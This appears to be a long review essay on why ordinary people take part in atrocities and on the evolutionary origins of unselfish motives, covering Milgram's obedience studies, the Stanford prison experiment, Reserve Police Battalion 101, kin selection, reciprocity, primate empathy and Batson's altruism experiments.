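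There are two main explanations for why ordinary people take part in atrocities. One is that only external constraints hold them back, and they turn cruel once an authority removes the threat of punishment. The other is that they are still acting on moral motives, such as loyalty, duty and fairness, but someone has turned those motives against outsiders. If the first explanation is right, people should hurt others freely as soon as they have permission. If the second is right, permission alone should have little effect, and people should need a cause and comrades before they will do harm.

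### Milgram's shock experiments

In 1961 and 1962 the psychologist Stanley Milgram recruited people from around New Haven, nearly all of them men, for what he said was a study of learning at Yale. An experimenter told each participant to give another man, the "learner", an electric shock for every mistake, increasing the voltage each time from 15 to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. In the best-known version, the learner complained about his heart at 150 volts and was screaming to be let out by 330, yet 26 of the 40 participants continued to 450. *Shock Treatment* (Haslam, Reicher and Millard, 2015) reports that psychiatrists had predicted about one person in a thousand would go that far.

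Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment, with widely varying results. *Meta-Milgram* (Nick Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined the 21 versions in which obeying meant going to 450 volts. Across these versions, 44 per cent of the 740 participants obeyed.

| Version | Continued to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Participant reads out the questions and someone else gives the shocks | 37 of 40 |
| Learner in another room, mentions heart trouble | 26 of 40 |
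| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| Participant holds the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves, but can be reached by telephone | 9 of 40 |
| Learner is the participant's friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
| Two other "teachers" refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
| Participant chooses the level of each shock | 1 of 40 |

The last version best tests the first explanation, because participants could give any shock they liked without being blamed. In *Obedience to Authority* (1974), Milgram reported that 38 of the 40 participants never went beyond 150 volts, the point of the learner's first loud protest. In another version, the experimenter told participants to stop while the learner urged them to continue, and all 20 stopped. If ordinary people strongly wanted to hurt others and lacked only permission, more of them should have gone further. But the learner was a pleasant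 stranger, and participants might have treated someone they hated differently.

Participants obeyed much less often when told to hurt a friend or relative than a stranger, as we would expect if, as Wilson concedes, sympathy favours kin. That version had only 20 participants, so the true rate of obedience could be anywhere from 3 to 38 per cent, but even 38 per cent is well below the usual rate for strangers.

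Some of Milgram's participants may have obeyed because they didn't believe they were hurting anyone. *Manufacturing Pessimism* (Lönnqvist, 2026) cites archival work by Gina Perry showing that many doubted the shocks were real. The neuroscientist Emilie Caspar avoided this problem by using real shocks. In *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* (2021), she reports that only 27 of about 800 volunteers refused her orders, 21 of them for prosocial reasons. Her results show that people will cause mild pain when told to, but the shocks were too weak to show that people would risk killing someone.

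### Obedience or commitment to a cause?

Milgram thought that participants entered an "agentic state", in which they focused on carrying out instructions and handed responsibility to the experimenter. Caspar's work gives this some support. When her volunteers followed orders, they felt less responsible than when they chose freely, and they showed less empathy and guilt.

Haslam, Reicher and Birney argue instead in *Questioning authority* that participants were "engaged followers" who continued because they identified with the experimenter and believed his research was worthwhile. When a participant hesitated, the experimenter had four standard replies, beginning with "please continue" and ending with "you have no other choice, you must continue". Only the last is plainly an order, and participants nearly always refused when they were given it.

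This is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone who heard the fourth reply had already resisted the first three. Haslam and his colleagues ran a separate study in which each participant heard only one of the four. The direct order again worked worst, and an appeal to the needs of the experiment worked best. But participants only had to attach unpleasant descriptions to groups of people, which is much easier than shocking a screaming man.

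Many of Milgram's participants later told him they were glad to have taken part. *Happy to have been of service* (Haslam, Reicher and colleagues, 2015) attributes this to Milgram having persuaded them that they were contributing to progress. However, they wrote to him after he had explained the study's purpose, and people who have just learned that they might have killed someone have good reason to welcome a noble explanation.

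The sociologists Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz examined what obedient participants said immediately after the experiment. Most often, participants explained that the learner was not really being harmed. Far fewer mentioned the importance of the research. In *Multiple compliant processes* (2018), a reply to Haslam and Reicher, Hollander and Turowetz argued that no single process explains the results. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (2025) lists other explanations that also seem plausible, including the awkwardness of openly defying an authority and the tendency to carry on with something once started. Each shock was only 15 volts stronger than the last, so a participant who refused at 300 volts had to explain to himself why he had agreed to 285.

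Milgram's experiments are strong evidence against the idea that many people secretly want to hurt strangers. They are also good evidence that people often obey an authority they trust despite their ordinary concern for a stranger. But we can't tell from them how many participants continued because they believed in the experiment's purpose and how many because they were too embarrassed to stop.

### The coached guards at Stanford

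The Stanford prison experiment seemed to show that people will mistreat others without being ordered to. In August 1971 the psychologist Philip Zimbardo randomly assigned 24 healthy students to be guards or prisoners in a mock prison in a university basement. Some guards became so cruel that he stopped the study after six days. He and his colleagues wrote that the guards' aggression was a "natural" consequence of wearing the uniform and having power.

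In 2018, the French researcher Thibault Le Texier published findings from the archive of the Stanford prison experiment showing that the staff had coached the guards. Haslam, Reicher and Van Bavel describe the main evidence in *Rethinking the nature of cruelty*. Before the prisoners arrived, Zimbardo told the guards that they could create boredom, fear and a sense of powerlessness. David Jaffe, a student who played the warden, then spent several hours briefing them. The guards had supposedly written the prison's 17 rules themselves, but 11 were copied from a mock prison that Jaffe had run earlier.

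Jaffe was also recorded pressing a reluctant guard, John Mark, to be tougher. Mark said that if it were up to him, he would do nothing and let things cool off. Jaffe replied that the experiment depended on the guards and that its results could lead to prison reform. Jaffe said "we", "us" or "our" 57 times, about once every 30 words. Mark still resisted. Another guard had left the study because he objected to the harassment he expected.

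In *Statement from Philip Zimbardo*, Zimbardo rejected the criticism and maintained that the study showed the power of situations. The coaching does not fully explain the guards' cruelty, since some were much crueller than others who had received the same briefing. But because of it, the study cannot show that ordinary people turn cruel merely because they have power. Reicher and Haslam later ran a prison study with the BBC in which they banned violence but did not tell the guards how to behave. Those guards showed no inclination to be cruel.

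Lönnqvist thinks psychologists have favoured such studies because dramatic, gloomy findings attract attention and give experts something to correct. In three introductory textbooks, he counted about four times as many pages on topics such as conformity, prejudice and aggression as on helping and cooperation. This is a good reason to check the gloomy findings against what people have done outside the laboratory, but it doesn't show that the findings are wrong, and a textbook may reasonably give more space to problems.

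### Reserve Police Battalion 101

The historian Christopher Browning reconstructed one such case in *Ordinary Men* (1992). Reserve Police Battalion 101 had just under 500 men, many of them middle-aged reservists from Hamburg. On 13 July 1942 their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, told them they had to shoot the Jewish women, children and old people of Józefów, a Polish village. He was close to tears. He reminded the men that bombs were falling on women and children in Germany, and offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to the task.

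About a dozen men stepped forward. The others rounded up the Jews and killed at least 1,500 people that day. Once the shooting began, more men dropped out by asking for other duties or hiding. Browning estimated that 10 to 20 per cent of those assigned to the firing squads avoided shooting. By the end of 1943 the battalion had shot at least 38,000 Jews and forced another 45,000 onto trains to the death camp at Treblinka.

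Fear of punishment cannot explain why so few men in Reserve Police Battalion 101 refused to shoot Jewish civilians. Their commander, Major Trapp, protected those who did refuse, and according to the historian Christopher Browning, no defence lawyer in the postwar trials ever documented a case of severe punishment for refusing to kill unarmed civilians. Browning gave more weight to conformity. A man who stepped out left a horrible job to his comrades, which looked like disloyalty. Most of those who refused said they were too weak, which avoided suggesting that the others were doing wrong.

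Most of the men also seem to have found the first massacre distressing. They came back shaken and drank heavily. One metalworker said that he had shot only children. He justified this as a sort of mercy, because the man next to him was shooting their mothers and he told himself that the children could not survive alone. But many of the men got used to the killing, and some came to enjoy it and volunteered for more. The first explanation may fit this minority better.

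Daniel Goldhagen used many of the same records in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996), and argued that the men killed because they hated Jews and thought Jews deserved to die. The evidence comes mainly from interrogations in the 1960s of 210 former members of the battalion. These men had strong reason to hide any hatred, because under German law such a motive could make a killing murder. Browning's account may therefore understate the role of hatred. Self-interest also played a part. One lieutenant who refused explained that he had his own business and did not need a career in the police, which suggests that men who wanted promotion found it harder to refuse.

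Still, neither Browning nor Goldhagen describes men who had long wanted to kill and had been held back only by the police. Historians have reached a similar conclusion about more senior Nazis. Adolf Eichmann, who organised deportations, said he had only followed orders, but Haslam and colleagues point out that he challenged his superior, Heinrich Himmler, when Himmler wavered over deporting the Jews of Hungary.

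### Does conscience switch off or take sides?

The psychologist Albert Bandura thought that people who do terrible things usually have normal moral standards but stop applying them. He called this moral disengagement. In *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (1999), he described eight ways people do this. They can present the act as serving a good cause, give it a harmless name, or compare it with something worse. They can pass responsibility to a superior or spread it across a group. They can ignore the harm, think of the victims as less than human, or blame them for what happens.

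Several of these are easy to recognise in Battalion 101. Trapp mentioned the bombing of Germany, and officials called deportation "resettlement". Experimental evidence also comes from a 1975 study by Bandura, Bill Underwood and Michael Fromson, in which students gave stronger shocks to people they had overheard described as an "animalistic, rotten bunch". They also gave stronger shocks when they shared responsibility for the shock level than when each was solely responsible.

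One objection is that many of these are excuses people make afterwards, so hearing them from a killer does not show that they helped him to kill. The experiment answers this only for dehumanisation and shared responsibility. Another objection is that the first mechanism doesn't belong on the list, because a man who sincerely believes that killing is his duty is following his conscience, not switching it off.

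In *Virtuous Violence* (2014), Alan Fiske and Tage Rai argued that most violence is morally motivated: the person who commits it feels that it is right or even obligatory. In their view, people use violence to keep their relationships the way they think relationships should be. A father beats a disobedient son to uphold authority, a gang takes revenge to get even, and a family kills a daughter to restore its honour. Fiske and Rai were describing how violent people see their actions, and did not think the actions were justified.

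They drew on a very wide range of cultures and periods, and their evidence makes it hard to believe that violence is usually a failure of self-control. But they did not count a representative sample of violent acts, so their claim about "most" violence is a guess. They also relied heavily on violent people's own explanations, and a man who beats his wife because he is angry and can get away with it may well talk about respect. Robbery and the planned killings typical of psychopathy fit their theory badly.

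Rai, Piercarlo Valdesolo and Jesse Graham (2017) compared the two theories in *Dehumanization Increases Instrumental Violence, but Not Moral Violence*. Describing victims in dehumanising terms made participants more willing to harm them for personal gain, but not for moral reasons. This makes sense if people who want to punish someone need to see the victim as a person who can deserve punishment and suffer from it. Most of the evidence comes from asking people about imaginary situations, so it is only suggestive, but it supports treating the two theories as explanations of different kinds of violence. Bandura's fits the policeman who thinks only about his part of the job, and Fiske and Rai's fits the one who thinks he is defending his country.

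### Could generosity and hostility have evolved together?

If loyalty to one's own group can so easily become hostility to another, the two may have a common origin. Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles explored this in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007), using a computer simulation of 20 groups of early humans. Each person was either altruistic or not, and either hostile to outsiders ("parochial") or tolerant.

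Neither altruism nor parochialism benefits the person who has it. In the simulation, an altruist gives up 0.01 units to produce 0.02 for his group, but the 26 members share this equally, so he gets back less than 0.001. A parochial person misses the benefits of trading with neighbours. If groups never fought, selection would eliminate both traits.

War helps groups with many parochial altruists spread, even though each fighter would have expected more children if he had been a different type. Two groups are more likely to be hostile if they have many parochial members, but only parochial altruists fight, because nobody else will risk death for the group. Suppose that parochial altruists make up 70 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of the other. If the groups are hostile, the chance of war is the difference between those shares, 30 per cent. In a war, 14 per cent of the fighters on both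 sides die. If the stronger side wins, it also kills 2.5 × 0.30, or 75 per cent, of the surviving losers, and its children take their places.

The simulated populations spent most of their time in one of two states. In one, most people were tolerant and selfish, and about a quarter of encounters between groups were hostile. In the other, about two-thirds were parochial altruists and three-quarters of encounters were hostile. The second state required that war kill 3.6 per cent of the population each generation, less than a third of the rate Bowles had estimated from archaeological and ethnographic evidence.

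The simulation shows only that generosity and hostility could have evolved together. Choi and Bowles themselves say that there is no evidence for the genes they imagined, and that teaching can redirect or even override hostility to outsiders. Critics also doubt that war was common enough for this to happen. Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg (2013) examined 148 killings in 21 societies of mobile foragers and found that lone killers committed more than half. Most of the killings arose from accidents, personal quarrels and similar causes, not from war. But recent foragers may be more peaceful than those of 20,000 years ago.

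Other critics accept that people favour their own group but doubt that they are generally hostile to others. Nir Halevy, Gary Bornstein and Lilach Sagiv (2008) gave players two ways to help their own group equally, one of which also harmed a rival group. Most who contributed chose the option that did no harm. The Robbers Cave study, in which two groups of boys at a summer camp became enemies, is poor evidence for natural hostility. According to Lönnqvist, the researchers destroyed property and blamed the other group, and they said little about an earlier camp where the boys had resisted attempts to set them against each other. Hostility to outsiders therefore seems easy to provoke, but people probably aren't hostile by default, in the sense of without leaders or a conflict to encourage it.

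### Unselfish and still wrong

Choi and Bowles call someone altruistic if he benefits his group even though it leaves him worse off, so a soldier who dies while burning down a neighbouring village qualifies. Judged by motive, he is as unselfish as a person who returns a stranger's wallet, but few people would call him good. So evidence that people have unselfish motives, or follow internalised norms when nobody is watching, doesn't show that they are good unless we also know whom they care about and what their norms require.

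Self-control can also help people take part in atrocities. Moral restraint usually means resisting something one wants to do, but most of the policemen at Józefów apparently did not want to shoot anyone. They needed self-control to overcome their revulsion and keep shooting. The men who gave in to their feelings and asked to be excused behaved better than the rest.

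## Can natural selection produce unselfish motives?

In *Evolution and Ethics* (1894), the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley, Charles Darwin's best-known defender, compared civilised society to a walled garden. Wild plants compete for soil outside the wall, while the gardener gives each plant inside enough room, shelters it from frost and pulls up the weeds. If he stopped, the wall would crumble and weeds would choke his imported plants. Huxley thought that law and morality similarly suppress the natural struggle between members of a society. He thought people inherit a desire to enjoy life and avoid pain, whatever the effect on others, because their ancestors needed it to survive, and that this desire would destroy society if nothing checked it.

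Huxley sounds like Xunzi here, but he also described natural feelings that check the desire. Parents and children love each other, and the long human infancy strengthens this affection. People also catch one another's feelings by reflex, often against their will. Huxley thought that conscience develops out of this sympathy as children learn to judge themselves as others would judge them. In the 1893 lecture that the essay introduces, he accepted that moral feelings had evolved, but added that immoral feelings had too, so a feeling's evolutionary origin was no reason to follow it.

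### De Waal's attack on veneer theory

De Waal traced veneer theory to Huxley and thought Huxley's account made human morality as hard to explain as piranhas deciding to become vegetarian. De Waal preferred Darwin's view that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once it became intelligent enough.

This criticism is unfair to Huxley, who did offer parental affection and sympathy as an explanation. He differed from de Waal mainly over how far these feelings can restrain people without constant upkeep. The biologist Michael Ghiselin is a better target. De Waal quotes his line "Scratch an 'altruist,' and watch a 'hypocrite' bleed", which is a claim about motives.

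Four commentators replied to de Waal in the book *Primates and Philosophers* (2006). One of them, the philosopher Philip Kitcher, suspected that veneer theory was a straw man. According to Pigliucci's *Primates, philosophers and the biological basis of morality* (2007), Kitcher thought the interesting positions lay between a veneer and a morality that is "solid to the core". William McGrew (2007), in a review also called *Primates and Philosophers*, likewise doubted that many informed people still believed the theory. De Waal had already noticed that nobody wanted the label of veneer theorist.

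The science writer Robert Wright also rejected the label, but suggested that people might inherit the veneer instead of learning it. On this view, natural selection gave people real moral feelings but biased those feelings towards self-interest. If so, people could have moral feelings without being taught them, and still stop acting on them when that requires too much sacrifice.

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard argued that people can ask whether they ought to act on a motive, and refuse if the answer is no. Pigliucci thinks this misses the point, because de Waal never denied that people differ greatly from apes. But this ability matters for moral restraint. Sympathy will stop someone from hitting a person he hates only if it is stronger than his anger, whereas someone who thinks hitting is wrong may hold back even when he feels no sympathy.

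The philosopher Peter Singer agreed that morality has evolutionary roots but denied that all of it comes from evolution. He compared morality to counting, which is useful for survival but leads by logic to higher mathematics, which isn't. Concern for strangers could similarly come from reasoning about feelings that evolved for family and friends.

De Waal answered by dividing morality into three levels: moral feelings, social pressure and reasoned judgement. He thought other primates have the first, parts of the second and very little of the third. In a passage Zaicu quotes in another review titled *Primates and Philosophers*, de Waal compared his critics to people who reach the top of a tower and declare the rest of the building irrelevant. This is a reasonable reply to Korsgaard and Singer, but Kitcher also objected that de Waal still had to say which kinds of concern chimpanzees feel and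 which of those matter for morality.

### Why a successful gene need not make a selfish person

A motive can spread genes without being a wish to spread them, as when a mother gets up for her crying baby. Concern for others could likewise have evolved because it benefited those who felt it, even if they never thought about the benefit.

The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson argued in *Unto Others* (1998) that selection would often favour unselfish motives in parents. Suppose one father wants his baby to be safe, and another only wants to stop feeling upset when it cries. Both will usually pick the baby up, but the second father could also feel better by going for a walk, so his baby would be less likely to survive. The philosopher Stephen Stich objected that selection could instead have given selfish parents an unshakeable belief that only looking after the baby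 will make them feel better. That solution seems roundabout, but evolution has produced many roundabout solutions. Sober and Wilson's argument therefore makes unselfish motives plausible but doesn't prove that people have them.

De Waal thinks unselfish motives can extend to strangers because an impulse does not depend on the benefits that led it to evolve. He also thinks deliberately selfish helping takes more intelligence than kindness, because the helper has to foresee what they will get in return.

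### Hamilton's rule

An animal that gives up food or safety for others should leave fewer offspring than one that doesn't, which makes the evolution of helping hard to explain. In *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour* (1964), the British biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that helping can spread among relatives because they often carry copies of the same genes.

Consider a gene that makes a woman help her sister. Suppose that helping reduces the number of children she raises by *c* and increases the number her sister raises by *b*. Relatedness, *r*, measures how much more likely the sister is to carry the gene than a random member of the population. The gene loses *c* through the helper and gains *r* × *b* through the sister, so it spreads if

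*rb* > *c*.

For full sisters, *r* is one half. In a simplified model, each person inherits this gene from only one parent, picked at random, and a share *p* of the population has the helping version. If one sister has the helping version, half the time the other inherited from the same parent and has it too. Otherwise, the other sister has the ordinary chance, *p*. Her overall chance is therefore ½ + ½*p*, which exceeds *p* by ½(1 − *p*). That is half of the largest possible excess, 1 − *p*, which she would have if she were certain to carry the helping version. Only the excess counts, because helping people who carry the helping version no more often than average does not make it more common.

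Suppose a woman gives her sister part of her harvest, so she raises 0.2 fewer children on average and her sister raises 0.6 more. Sisters have an *r* of one half, and selection favours the gift because 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, which is more than 0.2. If she gave the same food to a first cousin, whose *r* is one eighth, selection would oppose it because 0.125 × 0.6 is only 0.075. For a stranger *r* is about zero, so no benefit would be large enough.

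The rule can apply without anyone consciously working it out. It predicts that people will feel affection for those who, from experience, seem to be family. In *The Architecture of Human Kin Detection* (2007), Debra Lieberman, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides found that people were more willing to make sacrifices for a brother or sister if they had lived together longer as children, or if they had seen their mother care for the sibling as a baby.

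Kin selection predicts unselfish motives towards family. It can explain helping a stranger in secret only as a side effect of those motives, as in Wilson's attachment hypothesis.

### Returning favours and keeping a good name

In *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism* (1971), the American biologist Robert Trivers explained how helping could evolve between animals that are not related. Suppose that in each meeting two neighbours do each other a favour, which is worth *b* to the one who receives it and costs the other *c*. After each meeting there is a chance *w* that they will meet again, so they can expect 1/(1 − *w*) meetings in all. If both always help, each can expect to gain (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*). A cheat who takes the first favour without returning it gains *b*, but gets nothing afterwards. Helping is therefore the better strategy if

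(*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) > *b*, which simplifies to *wb* > *c*.

If a favour is worth 3 and costs 1, the neighbours need more than a one in three chance of meeting again.

Trivers thought that selection had favoured friendship, gratitude and guilt because these feelings keep such exchanges going. But a purely self-interested person would return favours too, so the theory is consistent with either motive. De Waal found signs of gratitude in chimpanzees. His team recorded which chimpanzees groomed each other in the morning, then gave the group bundles of leafy branches and recorded nearly 7,000 interactions over the food. Adults shared more with those who had groomed them earlier, but not with others, so a good mood from being groomed cannot explain the result. The chimpanzees may have felt grateful, or they may have expected more grooming.

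Reciprocity predicts that people won't help someone they are sure never to meet again, because *w* is then zero, but people are seldom sure. If you lose 1 unit by helping and would gain 10 from a lasting partnership, helping brings a net gain on average whenever the chance of meeting again is above 10 per cent. Andrew Delton and colleagues (2011) simulated this situation and found that selection could favour generosity even towards partners whom the simulated individuals believed they would not see again. This may be why some people are kind to strangers on trains. It is a less convincing explanation of why someone alone in a cubicle would truthfully report an unprofitable die roll, since no potential partner is present.

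Reputation lets a helper benefit from people other than the one helped. If *q* is the chance that others hear about a good deed, *b* is what their good opinion is worth, and *c* is what the helper gives up, helping benefits the helper when *qb* > *c*. This predicts that people will care how they look and help much less when nobody will know. The players who paid a dollar to leave the dictator game before the other person heard about it behaved much as the theory predicts. The theory is worse at explaining the honest people who turn down money in private, who are a minority in some countries and a majority in others. Robert Frank's idea that a reliable reputation requires a real habit of honesty can explain their behavior, but then they are no longer acting from a wish to look good at the time.

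### Being fair to be chosen

In *A mutualistic approach to morality*, Baumard, André and Sperber (2013) argue that people evolved a sense of fairness because they competed to be chosen as partners. Those who offered less than others were left out, while partners exploited those who offered more.

Suppose two equally skilled hunters can catch ten rabbits together, and each could easily find another partner who would split the catch equally. A hunter who offers his partner four rabbits will soon lose him to someone who offers five. If he offers six, he will keep only four when he could have had five. So the best offer is half. If one hunter contributes more, other partners will offer him more, so his fair share rises. This fits a finding Baumard and colleagues stress, that people in economic games adjust shares to effort and talent.

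On this account, the safest way to seem fair is to be fair, because other people gossip and a partner who is fair only when watched will eventually make a mistake. The theory therefore predicts a real concern for fairness that should continue in private, which explains better than simple reputation-seeking why some people won't cheat when nobody is looking. It also predicts that people will not take another person's earnings but will feel no duty to give away their own. Most players in List's experiment behaved this way when both players in a pair had worked for their money.

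But partner choice can also produce good behaviour without any concern for fairness. Cleaner fish eat parasites off larger fish, but they prefer the larger fish's protective mucus. Redouan Bshary and Alexandra Grutter (2006) found that fish waiting to be cleaned preferred cleaners they had seen behave well, and that cleaners ate less of their preferred food when others were watching. The cleaners presumably do this without a conscience. For partner choice to produce a real concern for fairness, something more must be true, such as that people find it hard to keep up a pretence among those who know them well.

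The theory also does not easily explain charity. Warneken, in *From partner choice to equity*, points out that people often set merit aside to help someone in need. People who would resent sharing with a lazy colleague will still stop to help a badly injured stranger, who has little to offer as a partner. Partner choice may explain why people feel cheating is wrong, but sympathy seems to need another explanation. Selection through punishment and through the success of groups with different customs may also have played a part.

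### Sympathy in apes and monkeys

If concern for others evolved before humans did, related animals should show some of it. De Waal describes experiments from the 1960s in which rhesus monkeys could get food by pulling a chain that also gave another monkey an electric shock. One monkey stopped pulling for five days and another for 12. The monkeys were more reluctant to shock one they knew. This is striking evidence of restraint, since they were hungry and nobody had taught them to stop or threatened them. But they may have stopped only because they disliked the other monkey's reaction, as in Blair's account of how children learn not to hit.

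De Waal's main evidence is consolation, in which a bystander approaches the victim of a fight and, for example, puts an arm around it. He and Angeline van Roosmalen first described this in chimpanzees in 1979. De Waal and Filippo Aureli (1996) reasoned that if bystanders were responding to distress, they should contact victims more than aggressors, and victims of serious attacks more than victims of mild ones. They found both patterns in chimpanzees but no consolation in macaques, so de Waal suggested that consolation might require the self-awareness that apes show when they recognise themselves in a mirror.

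That suggestion has not held up well. James Burkett and colleagues (2016), including de Waal, found that prairie voles groom a familiar vole that has just had a frightening experience, though voles are not known to recognise themselves in mirrors. Consolation may therefore need only a simple response to distress. It is also unclear whether chimpanzees console others for the others' sake. Sonja Koski and Elisabeth Sterck (2009) proposed that bystanders approach victims partly to protect themselves, because an upset chimpanzee may attack whoever is nearest.

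Experiments on giving food have also had mixed results. Joan Silk and colleagues (2005) let chimpanzees choose between feeding only themselves and feeding a companion too, at no loss to themselves. The chimpanzees chose to feed both sides no more often when a companion was present than when the other enclosure was empty. Victoria Horner and colleagues (2011), again including de Waal, used coloured tokens instead of an apparatus and found that chimpanzees preferred the option that fed both.

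### The monkeys and the cucumber

In de Waal's most famous experiment, on fairness, he and Sarah Brosnan (2003) taught capuchin monkeys to hand back a token for food. Monkeys that got a piece of cucumber usually accepted it. But when a neighbour got a grape for the same work, they often refused to hand over the token, or threw the cucumber out of the cage.

Capuchins that received grapes did not share them with the disadvantaged monkeys, so de Waal did not claim that the species has a human sense of fairness. Even on his interpretation, the experiment has little to do with moral restraint, because a capuchin that throws away its cucumber is objecting to its own treatment.

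The interpretation is now doubtful too. A monkey that has just seen a grape may simply be disappointed with cucumber, whoever gets the grape. Ritov, Völter and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, tested this by combining the original data from 23 studies, with 60,430 observations of 302 animals from 18 species. Many of the studies included a condition in which the experimenter showed the better food without giving it to a partner, so the researchers could separate responses to unfairness from disappointment.

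Across all species, an animal's odds of refusing were about 1.3 times as high when a partner got a better deal, but the difference was not statistically significant. The odds were about 1.7 times as high when the animal could see better food, whether or not a partner got it, and this difference was significant. When better food was visible, giving it to a partner made no difference on average.

Ritov and colleagues could not rule out an effect in every species. The data included only 43 capuchins, and their results are consistent with anything from slightly fewer refusals to more than twice the odds of refusal. The analysis also covered only tasks where animals accept or refuse food, and the researchers could not get the data from seven of the 30 eligible publications. Still, the original study tested only five capuchins, so the combined data deserve much more weight. The evidence for sympathy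 in other primates is better than the evidence for fairness, which fits the idea that sympathy and fairness have separate origins.

### Would you take Elaine's place?

In people, researchers can test motives more directly. From the late 1970s the American psychologist C. Daniel Batson argued that when we feel empathic concern (sympathy and tenderness) for someone in need, we want to help for that person's sake. The alternative is that seeing someone suffer is unpleasant and we help to stop feeling bad. Batson saw that these explanations lead to different predictions when it is easy to leave. Someone who only wants to end his own distress can then walk away, but someone who cares about the person suffering still has a reason to help.

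In *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?* (1981), Batson and colleagues had 44 female students watch a woman called Elaine on what they thought was live video. She seemed to be getting electric shocks, and said a childhood accident with an electric fence had made her afraid of them. The experimenter then asked whether the student would take her place. Some students had been told they needed to watch only two of the ten rounds, and others had been told they had to watch all ten. To vary empathy, the researchers made Elaine's values and interests seem either similar to the student's or very different.

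| Students who offered to take the shocks | Elaine seemed different | Elaine seemed similar |
|---|---|---|
| Could leave after two rounds | 18% | 91% |
| Had to watch all ten rounds | 64% | 82% |

When Elaine seemed different, most students helped only if they would otherwise have to watch her suffer. When she seemed similar, nearly all helped even when they could leave. Each group had only 11 students, so the percentages are rough, but the difference between two helpers and ten is hard to attribute to luck.

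But leaving the room might not end a student's distress, because she might expect to feel guilty or to keep thinking about Elaine. Eric Stocks, David Lishner and Stephanie Decker (2009) told some people that they would soon forget about the person in need and others that they would remember. Those who felt empathy helped in either case. Batson's group (1988) also found that people who felt empathy were about as pleased when the other person escaped the shocks by chance as when they themselves had helped. Like the finding that two-year-olds' pupils shrank when anyone helped, this counts against the idea that people help to feel proud.

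### Cialdini's rival explanation

The psychologist Robert Cialdini suggested a subtler selfish motive. In his view, feeling empathy for a suffering person makes us sad, and we help because we have learned that it cheers us up. In *Empathy-Based Helping: Is It Selflessly or Selfishly Motivated?* (1987), he and his colleagues gave some participants unexpected money or praise before asking for help. Feeling empathy did not lead these participants to help more. In a second study, the researchers gave people a harmless pill and said it would keep their mood from changing for a while. People who felt empathy helped less if they believed that helping could not improve their mood.

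David Schroeder and colleagues (1988) then used a similar pill but found that people who felt empathy mostly helped anyway. Batson's group (1989) told participants that they would soon watch something that would cheer them up, whether or not they helped. Those who felt empathy were still more likely to help. Cialdini's explanation may account for some helping, but these studies make it unlikely to account for all of it.

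Cialdini and colleagues (1997) then proposed that empathy makes people feel at one with the other person, so that helping him is partly helping themselves. When they took this sense of oneness into account, empathy no longer predicted who would help. Batson's group found the opposite in a study published the same year. It is also unclear whether oneness would make helping selfish, because a woman who feels close to a friend in pain still knows that the pain is her friend's, and she is trying to relieve it.

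Stich, John Doris and Erica Roedder reviewed these experiments in *Altruism* (2010) and concluded that Batson had made real progress against several selfish explanations but had not proved that altruism exists. That is fair, although no experiment could rule out every possible selfish motive. Any new selfish explanation must also account for the results that ruled out earlier ones, so the simple explanation that people sometimes care about others has become more likely. The evidence would be stronger if large studies with methods fixed in advance had repeated the escape experiments.

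Empathic concern also seems to take little effort. Researchers often ask participants either to imagine how a suffering person feels or to stay objective. In *Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?* (2020), William McAuliffe and colleagues combined many such experiments and compared both groups with people who got no instructions. Staying objective reduced concern, but imagining the person's feelings did not reliably increase it, so people apparently felt about as much concern without trying. But these experiments presented participants with a suffering person, and people who commit tax fraud seldom encounter their victims.

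Unselfish concern for one person can also lead people to wrong others. Batson and colleagues (1995) told participants about Sheri, a very ill child on a waiting list for treatment, and let them move her ahead of children who needed it more or had waited longer. About a third of those told to stay objective moved her up, compared with almost three-quarters of those told to imagine how she felt.

Most of Batson's participants favoured themselves when nobody had aroused their sympathy. In a 1997 experiment, students had to assign one of two tasks to themselves and the other to a stranger. One task offered a chance to win raffle tickets, and the other was dull. The researchers provided a coin and mentioned that most people thought tossing it was the fairest method. Ten students tossed it in private, and nine of them then took the better task. If all ten had followed a fair coin, nine or more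 would have got the better task only about 1% of the time.

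## Did punishment over many generations make people gentler?

Theories of kinship, exchange and partner choice explain what people gain by being good, but the American anthropologist Christopher Boehm focused on punishment. In *Moral Origins* (2012), he argued that foraging bands have no police, yet deal with bullies and cheats in much the same way all over the world. They begin with gossip and ridicule, move on to shunning or expulsion, and kill the offender if nothing else works. If our ancestors did this for thousands of generations, people who could not restrain themselves would have left fewer children than people with a conscience. Past punishment would then explain why people now show restraint even when nobody enforces it.

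One of Boehm's examples is Cephu, a Mbuti hunter whom the anthropologist Colin Turnbull knew in the Congo in the 1950s. The Mbuti drive animals into a long line of nets, and Cephu secretly set his own net in front of the others. When the other Mbuti found out, they called him an animal, laughed at him and would not give him a seat. One man told him he was welcome to go and live elsewhere. Cephu's group of a few families was too small to hunt well alone, so he apologised and gave up his meat.

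Executions are harder to document. *The Effects of Extra-Somatic Weapons on the Evolution of Human Cooperation* cites a study of 22 killings among the !Kung of southern Africa, from before outside authorities imposed their laws. Four seem to have been community-approved killings of violent, disruptive people. The other 18 were not punishments of this kind.

Boehm's argument does not require many executions, though. Suppose that in every generation bands killed the most aggressive man in every thousand before he had children, that genes accounted for 40 per cent of the differences in aggressiveness, and that the aggressive men who survived had no more children than anyone else. The killings would lower average aggressiveness among future fathers by about 0.0034 standard deviations. Because only men are killed, the effect on the next generation is half that, and because only 40 per cent of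 it is heritable, the average would fall by about 0.0007. At this rate, it would fall by a full standard deviation in about 1,500 generations, or less than 40,000 years. In many primates, however, aggressive males have more offspring than others, and even a small advantage of this kind would cancel out the effect of such rare executions.

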